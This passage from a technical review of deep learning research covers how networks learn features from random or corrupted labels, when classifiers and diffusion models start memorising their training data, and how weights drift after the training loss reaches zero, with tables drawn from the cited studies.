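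The lowest layer sometimes changes again after settling. In the ResNet-18 trained with Adam, the first layer's activations late in training were more similar to those of a randomly initialised network than to its own activations at the checkpoints with the lowest test error. Sharon and Dar found the same when they compared them with the activations of a network from a different random initialisation. It didn't happen with SGD, in narrower versions of the network, or when they changed a setting to effectively turn off Adam's rescaling.

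They checked this with a second measure. They trained a linear probe on each of two checkpoints of the same layer and counted how often the probes agreed on 2,500 artificial images from each of 500 planes through the input space. This measure also showed the first layer moving back towards its random state, but only temporarily. Agreement between the probes changed over a wider range than CKA did, which suggests that the features relevant to the task had changed more than CKA indicated.

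### What networks learn from random labels

With true labels, features and predictions usually improve together, so it is hard to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Random labels make this easier because nothing about the photographs predicts them. If the true classes still become easier to read from a layer, the improvement must come from the photographs and the way the network was trained on them.

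Without data augmentation, this mostly doesn't happen. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels and then probed every part of it with correctly labelled photographs. Their probe gives each new photograph the most common class among the 20 training photographs with the closest activations. Its accuracy on new photographs was:

| Part of the network | Before training | After training on random labels |
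|---|---|---|
| First stage | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Second stage | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Third stage | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Fourth stage | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Encoder's output | 40.2% | 12.4% |
| Projector's hidden layer | 38.4% | 10.5% |
| Network's output | 24.2% | 10.5% |

The early layers lost little accuracy, but they didn't improve either. Accuracy in the later layers fell close to chance. To fit random labels, these layers had to group unrelated photographs together, and the classes became much harder to read from their output.

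The early layers may still learn something useful. According to Anagnostidis and colleagues, a 2020 study by Maennel and co-authors found that pre-training on random labels can sometimes speed up later training on true labels, and that the very first layers learn features that depend on the data even when the labels are random. This is consistent with the table, because a layer can adapt to the edges and colours common in photographs, and so speed up later training, without making cats easier to tell from trucks.

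Data augmentation changed the result on harder datasets too, as it did in the earlier comparison of encoder and projector. Training on random labels with augmentation raised the probe's accuracy on the encoder from 16.6% to 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 33.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Training on true labels with augmentation gave much better features, with probe accuracy of 68.2% on CIFAR-100 and 46.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

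To find which layers had fitted the random labels, the team probed each layer twice, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. Throughout the encoder, probe accuracy on the true labels was higher than before training, while accuracy on the random labels was barely above chance. In the projector, accuracy was near chance on the true labels and high on the random ones. In this experiment, at least, the network learned features in the encoder and fitted its predictions in the projector.

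However, the network didn't form features and fit the labels at clearly separate times. For about 3,000 epochs neither the training loss nor the probe's accuracy improved, and then both began to improve quickly. In this case, the network seems to have needed the features in order to fit the labels.

Augmentation preserves the class of a photograph, but giving the network more examples of each class does not seem to explain why it helps when labels are random. Anagnostidis and colleagues tested this explanation on 1,000 training photographs with random labels. Instead of distorting each photograph, they replaced it with one of 50 different photographs of the same true class. If a cat's random label was "truck", the network saw 50 different cats labelled "truck". With true labels, this method gave 82.7%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary augmentation. With random labels, it gave only 12.4%,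 while ordinary augmentation of the same 1,000 photographs gave 54.7%.

The likely reason is that distorted versions of one photograph have much more in common with each other than 50 photographs of different cats do. A network can fit them all at once if it learns to ignore cropping and changes of colour. Further experiments suggest that there are too many versions to memorise separately. When the team gave every distorted version its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of versions grew, until the network could no longer fit them within 5,000 epochs. When all versions of a photograph shared one random label, more versions led to better features, up to a point.

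The team also measured directly how far the network had learned to ignore the distortions. They divided the average squared distance between the activations for two versions of the same photograph by the average squared distance between those for different photographs:

invariance ratio = distance between versions / distance between photographs.

A ratio of 0 would mean that the distortions make no difference. The ratio was 0.867 before training and 0.989 after training on random labels without augmentation. With augmentation, it fell to 0.680 for random labels and 0.691 for true ones. By this measure, training with augmentation reduced the network's sensitivity to the distortions about as much with random labels as with true ones.

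Anagnostidis and colleagues suspect that the neural tangent kernel, a well-known theory of very wide networks, can't explain their result. The theory treats training as if the weights hardly move from their starting values, so a network would keep the features it started with, but their encoder's features clearly improved.

### Good features and poor predictions

Most real datasets contain both correct and wrong labels. In two papers, Ketha and Ramaswamy studied what remains inside networks that have memorised such data. For *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they trained several kinds of network on standard image datasets. They redrew each training label at random with a fixed probability and trained until the network had fitted nearly all the labels or had reached 500 epochs.

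Their probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network. For each class, it finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the layer's activations. It assigns a new photograph to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the photograph's activations. When they redrew each label with 80% probability, the probe's test accuracy on MNIST was over 80%, compared with 34% for the network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the figures were about 75% and 25%. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, probing the best layer gave more than twice the network's accuracy at 80% corruption, but no advantage at 20%.

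Simple arithmetic partly explains these results. With ten equally common classes, redrawing 80% of the labels at random makes 72% of them wrong. The photographs labelled "cat" would then be about 28% cats and 8% each of the nine other classes. Cats are by far the largest group, so a method that looks for what is typical of the label can recover the right class. A network that has to fit every label can't average out the errors in this way.

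Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the probe with the true labels after training. Even when the network had trained on entirely random labels, the probe reached a test accuracy of 95% on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that memorising networks keep a hidden ability to generalise. But Alain and Bengio's result with an untrained network suggests that part of that ability may have been there before training.

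*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) compares the angle probe's accuracy on the best layer of a trained network with its accuracy on the best layer of an untrained one. At lower levels of label corruption, the probe was always more accurate on the trained network. At 80% corruption, it was more accurate on the untrained network in three of the seven combinations of network and dataset. One of these was the MNIST network on which the probe scored over 80% after training, while the network itself scored 34%. In that case, training on the corrupted labels had reduced what the probe could recover. At the lower levels, the comparison supports the claim that the networks learned useful features and kept them.

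The second paper also measured the probe's accuracy throughout training. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's own test accuracy rose together and peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and then levelled off. So the features appeared at about the same time as the correct predictions, but got worse more slowly.

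How much worse the features seem to get depends on the probe. The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, trained to predict the corrupted labels, usually fell along with the network's test accuracy in at least one or two layers. Someone using only that probe might have concluded that memorisation had destroyed the features in those layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the ordinary probe does badly because, like the network, it is trained to fit the wrong labels. Their own probes instead describe only the shape of each labelled group.

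To test whether the network itself could use these features, they then built a linear probe that represents each class by a single direction, the main one along which the class's activations lie in the last hidden layer. They replaced the output layer's weights with these directions, set its constant terms to zero and left all other weights unchanged. The network then makes exactly the same predictions as the probe.

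In most cases, the edit raised late-training test accuracy without further training. In several edited networks, accuracy on the corrupted training set settled at roughly the share of labels that were correct, which suggests that these networks had stopped fitting most of the wrong labels. In the running example, the classifier would probably call the mislabelled cat a cat again.

This is stronger evidence than a probe of a middle layer, because the edit changed only the map from features to outputs. The features in the last hidden layer were already good enough, but the output layer mapped them poorly to predictions. The main exception was the ResNet-18, where the edit often made predictions worse, especially at lower levels of corruption. Probes did best on its early layers, and nobody has yet found a way to pass the information they recover there directly to the output.

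The improvement also tended not to last. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made the same edit at epoch 40 and then trained for another 60 epochs on the corrupted labels, test accuracy often fell again, though usually less far than without the edit. They ran each of these experiments only once.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe shows that information is available in a layer, but the rest of the network may ignore it. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran one experiment in reverse, taking networks trained on true labels and building their probe with scrambled ones. For some networks and datasets, the probe could reproduce a large share of the scrambled labels for the training photographs. The activations were detailed enough for the probe to memorise these labels, which the network had never seen.

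The opposite mistake is also possible, because a feature can matter a great deal to a network yet hardly show up in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 zeros and ones to compute two features, each with a separate output. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd.

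The network learned to output both features perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two directions with the most variation, the inputs formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was hardly visible. Someone who saw only that plot might conclude that the network only copied a digit.

The easy feature dominated only partly because the network learned it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap shrank but the easy feature still dominated.

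The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variation in its activations due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one. This growth could also mislead a researcher into thinking that the network was still learning the easy feature. Any attempt to date learning from activations alone, including the CKA comparisons, has this problem, because a large change in a layer's activations may come from a feature that the network already outputs correctly.

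Even before training, when the network had not yet learned to predict anything, a linear probe could decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. To find out whether a network uses a feature that a probe can decode, an experimenter has to change the activations or the weights and see whether the predictions change.

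## When networks memorise noise

Researchers can detect noise memorisation from a network's predictions, without a probe, if they know which labels are wrong. They therefore corrupt a known share of the training labels. After each epoch, they measure the retained fraction (the share of corrupted examples to which the network assigns the true label) and the memorised fraction (the share to which it assigns the planted wrong label). In the running example, they would check whether the network classifies the mislabelled cat as a cat, a truck or something else.

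### The first timing experiments

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the rest. The team concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise.

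Another of their experiments supports this. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, presumably because the easy ones fit patterns that a network learns quickly. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict.

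The other measurement was the share of held-out images whose predicted class flips after a change too small for a person to notice. This share rose during training, and sharply once the network began fitting the wrong labels. To fit isolated wrong labels, a network has to draw more complicated boundaries between the classes, so more images end up close to a boundary.

Arpit and colleagues also found that some regularisers slow memorisation without much harm to ordinary learning. The most effective was dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. With a suitable setting, dropout lowered a network's accuracy on random training labels without lowering the same kind of network's accuracy on real held-out images.

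Their evidence on timing comes from comparing accuracy on the training set with accuracy on held-out images, so it doesn't directly show which training examples the network had fitted by a given epoch. Liu and co-authors (2020) tracked the corrupted examples separately. Baygorrea and Gomes attribute the retained and memorised fractions to Liu and co-authors.

### When the wrong labels take over

Baygorrea and Gomes measured both fractions after every epoch in a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 670,000 weights. They trained it on the 60,000 MNIST digits for 200 epochs with Adam, after replacing a fixed share of the labels with wrong ones chosen evenly from the other nine digits. The figures are averages over ten runs.

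| Wrong labels | Retained fraction at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Memorised fraction reaches 10% | Memorised fraction reaches 50% | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (epoch 5.6) | epoch 11.0 | epoch 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (epoch 4.9) | epoch 12.0 | epoch 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (epoch 4.1) | epoch 11.8 | epoch 20.9 | 43.0% |
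| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (epoch 3.1) | epoch 10.3 | epoch 23.2 | 20.0% |

In one experiment, 12,000 of the training digits (20%) had wrong labels. After five epochs, the network classified about 11,560 of these digits correctly and gave at most 3% of them the wrong labels it had been trained on. By epoch 18, it gave half of them their wrong labels, and by epoch 200, nearly all. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the network first learned to recognise most of the digits.

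The change was gradual. With 20% wrong labels, the network took until about epoch 44 to memorise 90% of them, and with 80% wrong labels, until about epoch 72. Some digits did not switch directly from their true label to their planted one. At the highest noise level, around epoch 16, the network gave 36% of the corrupted digits neither label.

Memorising the wrong labels also greatly reduced accuracy on new digits, even though different people wrote MNIST's training and test digits. Final test accuracy was equal to or slightly above the share of correct training labels (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%), which is roughly what one would expect from a method that gives each new digit the label of the most similar training digit. The proof of lasting test error in the signal-and-noise model relied on test inputs that reused the noise of training examples, but these networks made many errors without such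 reuse.

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Baygorrea and Gomes held out 1,000 digits, corrupted their labels in the same way, and chose the epoch with the highest accuracy on those noisy labels. Across the four noise levels, test accuracy at the chosen epoch was 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points below that of the best epoch, compared with 12 to 66 points below at the end of training. Noisy held-out labels still work for choosing the epoch because the network never trained on them, so it can't have memorised their errors.

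Loss in the early epochs also helps to identify the wrong labels. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled digit, the mislabelled digit has the higher average loss over the first ten epochs at least 97.7% of the time, at every noise level in the table. When the loss is averaged over the first 50 epochs instead, the figure falls to 72% at the highest noise level, because by then the network has fitted many of the wrong labels.

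Test accuracy also ended far below its peak when Baygorrea and Gomes used SGD, added weight decay, or trained on Fashion-MNIST, but they used the same small network throughout. Both fractions are also computed only from the network's outputs, so they show when memorisation happened but not where in the network it happened.

### Why the true labels win at first

Much of the early advantage comes from correct labels outnumbering each kind of wrong label. In a class of 1,000 images where 20% have wrong labels, spread evenly over nine other classes, 800 images pull the network towards the right answer and only about 22 pull it towards each wrong one. As long as the network treats all the images in the class alike, it will predict the true class for all of them, including the 200 with wrong labels.

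Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which makes the pull easy to calculate. The network turns its outputs into a probability for each class. Suppose that it gives every image in this class the same probability p of belonging to the true class. Each correctly labelled image then pushes the output for the true class up by 1 − p, and each mislabelled one pushes it down by p. The net push is

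800(1 − p) − 200p = 800 − 1,000p.

An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the net push towards the true class starts at about 700. The net push towards a wrong class with probability q is about 22 − 1,000q, which starts at about −78. The network therefore quickly becomes more confident in the true class and less confident in the others.

If a share ρ of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, the true label is still the most common one as long as 1 − ρ is greater than ρ/9, which holds when ρ is below 90%. This is why networks can still learn so much from data with 80% noise. The argument depends on the even spread. In some runs, Baygorrea and Gomes instead gave every corrupted digit the next digit's label, so all the corrupted 3s became 4s. The counts below are for a class of 1,000 images, and the last column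 gives the measured memorised fraction.

| Wrong labels | Images with the true label | Images with the commonest wrong label | Memorised fraction after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over nine classes | 800 | 22 | 0.6% |
| 40%, spread over nine classes | 600 | 44 | 0.8% |
| 80%, spread over nine classes | 200 | 89 | 2.4% |
| 40%, all in the next class | 600 | 400 | 21.0% |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of wrong labels but very different early predictions. Little of the 21% is memorisation, because the figure would still have been about 19% if the network's predictions had not depended on which digits were mislabelled. The network had started to confuse one class with the next because so many digits were labelled that way.

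People tend to confuse classes that look alike, so human labelling errors are probably more like the last row than the others. This may help explain why networks fitted real labelling errors on CIFAR-10 more easily than artificial ones.

Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every training label with a wrong one. Of every 1,000 images of a given digit, about 111 were labelled as each of the other nine digits, and none were labelled correctly. Test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned which digit each image was not. When they instead drew every label at random from all ten digits, including the correct one, test accuracy was about 10%.

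### Why the advantage fades

The net push on the true class, 800 − 1,000p, falls to zero when p reaches 0.8. At that point, each of the 800 correctly labelled images pushes up by 0.2 and each of the 200 mislabelled ones pushes down by 0.8, so both groups push with a total of 160 and cancel out. The network can't reduce its loss on this class any further while it treats all the images alike.

The network can still improve by telling the images apart. A mislabelled image pushes the output for its wrong label up by about 0.98, nearly five times as hard as a correctly labelled image pushes for its label. While the network was learning what the class has in common, the correctly labelled majority outweighed this push. But the other images in the class push little against the use of one image's peculiarities, such as an odd stroke in a digit or a patch of background behind the cat, so the network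 starts to use them. As it separates the mislabelled images from the correctly labelled ones, the wrong labels account for more and more of the remaining gradient, as in the signal-and-noise model.

This calculation is a simplification, because a real network begins to tell images apart before the balance point, and some images in a class are much easier than others. It still explains why the two periods overlap and why memorisation follows without any change in the optimiser or the loss.

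Test error can fall again after a network has fitted the noise. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and co-authors described large networks whose test error falls, rises as they fit wrong labels, and then falls again if training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks recovered little, if at all, since their test error after 200 epochs was still at least 12 percentage points above its minimum. A rise in test error during training is therefore good evidence that a network is fitting noise, but a later fall doesn't mean that it has forgotten the noise.

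### Image generators that copy

Memorisation is easier to see in a network that generates images, because it can produce a copy of a training image. Most of the evidence on when memorisation happens comes from diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to each training image, ranging from a little to enough to hide the image completely, and train the network to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

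There are no wrong labels here, but there is still something for the network to memorise. Suppose that the network sees a noisy image

x = a · (training image) + σ · (random noise),

where a and σ set the mixture. The guess that minimises the training loss is a weighted average of all the training images, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − a·xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

If one training image's squared distance from x is 20σ² smaller than another's, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. When little noise is left, the weighted average is therefore almost exactly the nearest training image, and a model that minimised its loss perfectly would only reproduce its training set.

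Diffusion models differ from classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new photographs, as the 2016 experiment with true labels showed. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly cannot produce new images. If a large model produces new images, something must have kept it from the best possible fit, and limited training time is one possible cause.

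### Larger datasets delay copying

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At regular intervals, they generated 10,000 images and measured quality by how closely the images' statistics matched those of real photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

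In a network with 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. The network began copying its training images after about 300 steps per image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 1.2 million for 4,096. The period in which it makes good new images therefore gets longer as the dataset grows. By the same arithmetic, this period would disappear at around 330 photographs, because copying would begin as soon as quality levelled off.

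Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger models, with about 500 million weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The training loss and the loss on held-out images fell together at first, then separated when copying began. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the generated images for the largest dataset and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest dataset as the two losses separated, the model produced good images and no copies.

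The paper's most convincing experiment used two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no photographs in common. At each checkpoint, both models generated images from the same starting noise, using the same random numbers. For a long time, they produced nearly identical faces, so they must have learned something about faces in general. Then the outputs diverged, and each model's images increasingly resembled those in its own training set. A quality score can't show this change, because a set of copied photographs also has realistic statistics.

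The counting argument may explain why the delay grows with the dataset. The training loss is an average over n images. A feature that all faces share affects every term in the average, so its gradient doesn't depend much on n, but a detail that helps with only one photograph affects just one term. The gradient for that detail is about 1/n as large, so the network takes about n times as long to learn it. Favero and colleagues make this precise for kernel regression, where the features are fixed in advance. Near each training image, the perfect fit needs a narrow correction that points towards that image, and they show that the time needed to learn these corrections grows at least in proportion to n.

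Arpit and colleagues had seen something similar in classifiers. When they replaced some training images with random pixels, adding examples lengthened the time needed to fit the training set much more than it did with real images.

Larger networks start copying their training data sooner when the amount of data stays the same. In Bonnaire and colleagues' models, doubling the width of the layers halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. This is compatible with Montanari and Urbani's theory, in which wider networks overfit later, because in that theory the amount of data grows with the number of weights. Doubling the width of Bonnaire and colleagues' networks roughly quadrupled their weights. If the number of training photographs had also quadrupled, copying would have started twice as late as in the narrower networks.

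### Is repetition the cause?

Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of 512 images, so 300 training steps per image in the dataset means that the model sees each image about 150,000 times, whatever the dataset's size. The obvious explanation is that a model starts to copy an image after seeing it a certain number of times.

Bonnaire and colleagues reject this explanation. They report that the time at which copying begins is still proportional to the size of the dataset when every training step uses all the images. Each image then appears once per step whatever the size of the dataset, yet a model trained on a larger dataset needs more repetitions before it starts to copy, as expected from the argument about the average.

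Marion and Wu's results on CIFAR-10 fit the simpler explanation better. They confirmed that the onset of memorisation is proportional to the size of the dataset, but they also found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before it began, so the number of passes over the data stayed about the same. They used Adam and batches of 16 to 128 images, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues used SGD, and either difference could matter. All of these experiments involve repeated passes over a fixed dataset, so they provide little evidence about models that see each example only once or twice, and language models can memorise some passages early in pre-training.

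Marion and Wu argue that the delay largely explains why diffusion models trained on large datasets seldom copy, because copying would take more training time than any reasonable budget allows. That is plausible for most images, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that large image generators such as Stable Diffusion do reproduce some of their training images. A rule for the dataset as a whole doesn't predict when a model will copy a particular image.

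Favero and colleagues also tested a diffusion model for text. The experimenter hides random parts of the text instead of adding noise, and the network learns to fill them in. They trained a model with 165 million weights on between 64 and 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia, each about 256 characters long. Its predictions on new text improved at first, then suddenly got worse, and the model began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training passages. This again happened after a training time proportional to the size of the dataset. The test shows that the pattern also occurs with text, but the datasets were tiny for such a large model, so it doesn't show when a model trained on a large body of text would start to copy.

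A model can start to memorise before it has learned all the general patterns. Favero and colleagues trained another model on an artificial language whose sentences follow several levels of nested rules. With a large training set, the model learned all the levels before it started to memorise. With a moderate one, it had learned only the lowest levels by that point. A larger training set delays memorisation but has much less effect on how long the model takes to learn the rules.

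### Overfitting without copying

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fitting the training set too closely from copying from it, two events that have so far looked the same. The paper mathematically analyses very wide networks whose weights hardly move from their starting values. The number of training examples is of the same order as d, the number of values in each input, such as pixels.

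| Training time | What the model has fitted | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about d | The strongest correlations between the input values | New samples with similar correlations |
| A higher power of d | Almost all of the training loss | Neither realistic samples nor copies |
| Longer than any power of d | The exact minimum of the training loss | Copies of the training data |

In the middle period, the model adds a narrow correction around each training example. These corrections bring the training loss close to zero, but they almost never affect generation because the model rarely comes close enough to a training example. Meanwhile, the rest of the model loses the correlations it had learned. The model is then badly overfitted but still can't copy its training examples.

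Bonnaire and colleagues' networks also began to overfit, with a gap opening between training and test loss, some time before they produced their first copies. The theory doesn't match their results closely, though. Their networks started to copy after a time proportional to the number of images, while the theory requires a time longer than any power of d. Even at its best, the model in the theory can only generate samples from a Gaussian distribution. Such samples can reproduce which pixels tend to be bright together, but they wouldn't look like real faces. According to the theory paper, a model would need to learn features, or have a more specialised architecture or simpler data, to do better.

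The middle period may still be relevant to a puzzle in Marion and Wu's experiments. They expected the quality of generated images to improve until copying began and then get worse. Instead, in a model trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, the statistics of the generated images moved towards those of real photographs, then away from them, then towards them again. This happened whether they compared the generated images with the training images or with new ones. Between the two improvements, the model had a low training loss but generated poor images, much as in the theory's middle period. If it then began to copy, the statistics would improve again because it would be reproducing real photographs.

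This is only a resemblance, and Marion and Wu did not establish the cause. They checked whether the model was learning to remove large and small amounts of noise at different times, but found no clear pattern. They didn't see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet.

### What changes inside the map from noise to image

The loss and the copies of training images show when a diffusion model memorises, but not how its computation has changed. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the network amplifies very small changes to each input in different directions. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, one direction came to dominate the others when the input was moderately noisy. This dominance grew from checkpoint to checkpoint as the model produced more copies.

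They also reduced copying by penalising the strongest amplification during training. In models that were already trained, they could detect when a partly generated image was heading towards a copy and steer it away by changing the step along the dominant direction. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation between checkpoints because they show that changing the response changes how much the model copies. But the dominant direction is in the space of images, and the response they measured depends on all the layers together, so the result doesn't identify any weights that hold the memorised faces.

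## What changes after the training data are fitted

A network's weights can keep changing long after the network has fitted every training label. Test error sometimes falls during this period, so several researchers have proposed that implicit regularisation mostly happens once the network has little left to fit. Theory supports this for some kinds of training, but in others the same kind of regularisation starts while the training loss is still falling.

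### Why many weight settings fit the same data

Suppose a network has D weights and must output exactly the right number for each of n training examples. Each example imposes one equation on the weights. If these equations are independent, the solutions form a surface with D − n dimensions, as Li, Wang and Arora point out in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). The small Inception network in the 2016 random-label experiment had 1.65 million weights. Fitting ten exact outputs for each of 50,000 photographs would impose 500,000 equations, leaving about 1.15 million dimensions in which the weights could move without changing any training output.

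The smallest example has two weights, u and v, and one training example. The model's output is f = uv, the target is 1, and the loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)².

The loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1, which includes the points (4, 0.25) and (1, 1). These solutions differ in curvature, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weights change. The curvature perpendicular to the curve is u² + v², which is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1).

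For larger models, researchers summarize curvature with sharpness, which is the curvature in the most curved direction, and total curvature, which is the sum of the curvatures along a full set of perpendicular directions. The two are equal in this example because only one direction is curved.

The gradient is zero at every solution on the curve, so plain gradient descent with a small learning rate stops at the first one it reaches. Training can reach a different solution after that only if something keeps the weights moving.

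### The slow growth of the margin

With the cross-entropy loss, the weights keep changing because the loss never reaches zero. A linear classifier that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making its weights larger, which makes its predictions more confident. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out how the direction of the weights changes as they grow.

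They considered two classes that a linear boundary can separate. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight vector is

w(t) = ŵ · log t + remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the direction with the largest margin, which here means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The weights grow forever, but their direction settles on the boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples.

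Once the training data are fitted, the gradient gives each example a weight of about e^(−output), where the output is the score in favour of its label. If two examples have outputs of 2 and 3, the first counts about 2.7 times as much as the second. As the model's weights grow, so do the outputs. When the outputs are five times as large, at 10 and 15, the first example counts about 148 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the decision boundary affect its direction.

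The margin approaches its maximum extremely slowly. After t training steps, the loss has shrunk in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the maximum has shrunk only in proportion to 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the gap halves.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs and measured its performance on held-out validation photographs:

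| Epoch | Size of the last layer's weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A rising validation loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has started to memorise noise, and the error rate is a better guide.

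The table only modestly supports the idea that a late period of training is useful. Validation error fell 3.3 percentage points by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training photographs, but only 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs.

A larger margin also doesn't protect against wrong labels. The theorem treats every training label as correct, so if a classifier can fit the photograph of a cat labelled "truck", the boundary with the largest margin must be at least that margin away from the photograph too. Mislabelled examples are likely to be close to the boundary, where they have the most influence late in training.

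The slow pace is partly due to the choice of learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the steps shrink as the loss does. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studied variable step sizes that speed up the growth of the margin, and its experiments suggest that the improvement may extend to nonlinear networks. According to *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020), Ji and Telgarsky proved that with aggressive step sizes the gap can shrink in proportion to 1/t. In Soudry and colleagues' simulations, momentum made little difference to the final direction, but the Adam optimiser did not reach the boundary with the largest margin.

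### Drift among solutions with zero loss

A squared loss can reach zero, after which something else must move the weights. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), random label noise keeps them moving. Each training step adds a new random error to the label, whereas the cat in the running example keeps the label "truck" throughout training. The new errors average out, so there is no fixed wrong label to memorise.

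The two-weight model shows where the weights go. Suppose that the target at each step is 1 + ε, where ε is randomly either 0.5 or −0.5, and let a = η(uv − 1 − ε), where η is the learning rate. One step of SGD gives

new u = u − av and new v = v − au.

Squaring and subtracting gives

(new u)² − (new v)² = (1 − a²)(u² − v²).

The sign of the error doesn't matter, because a² is positive either way. Unless a is zero, each small step reduces the difference between u² and v², so the weights drift from (4, 0.25) towards (1, 1), the flattest solution nearby.

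With η = 0.01, the model fits the target in a few dozen steps, at a point near (4, 0.25). The difference between u² and v² then halves about every 27,000 steps, so the total curvature takes a little over 100,000 steps to fall from 16 to about 2.2. Halving the learning rate would make the drift about four times slower.

The same thing happens in larger models. The noise pushes the weights back and forth across the surface of solutions. Because the curvature varies from place to place, these movements don't quite cancel, and on average the weights drift slowly along the surface towards lower total curvature. Blanc and colleagues proved this for short stretches of training. Li and colleagues extended the result to about 1/η² steps, long enough for the weights to move substantially, though their proof applies in the limit of very small learning rates.

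Blanc and colleagues trained a two-layer network with noise to fit a curve through a few points. The error first fell close to zero. Much later, the curve became simpler, with a length of about 4.3, compared with 5.2 for a network trained without the noise.

But lower curvature doesn't always mean a better model. If the two-weight model multiplies its input by uv, then (u, v) = (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) make identical predictions for every input, so the drift from the first to the second makes the solution flatter without improving it.

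Li and colleagues found a model in which the drift does help. The model is linear, and each coefficient is u² − v², where u and v are weights used only for that coefficient. Only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero. The flattest fit has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. With k nonzero coefficients out of d, SGD with fresh label noise needs a number of examples proportional to k · ln d. If 10 of 10,000 coefficients are nonzero, k · ln d is about 92. Gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 1,000 examples in the same case, its expected error would still be at least 90% of the error of a model that always outputs zero.

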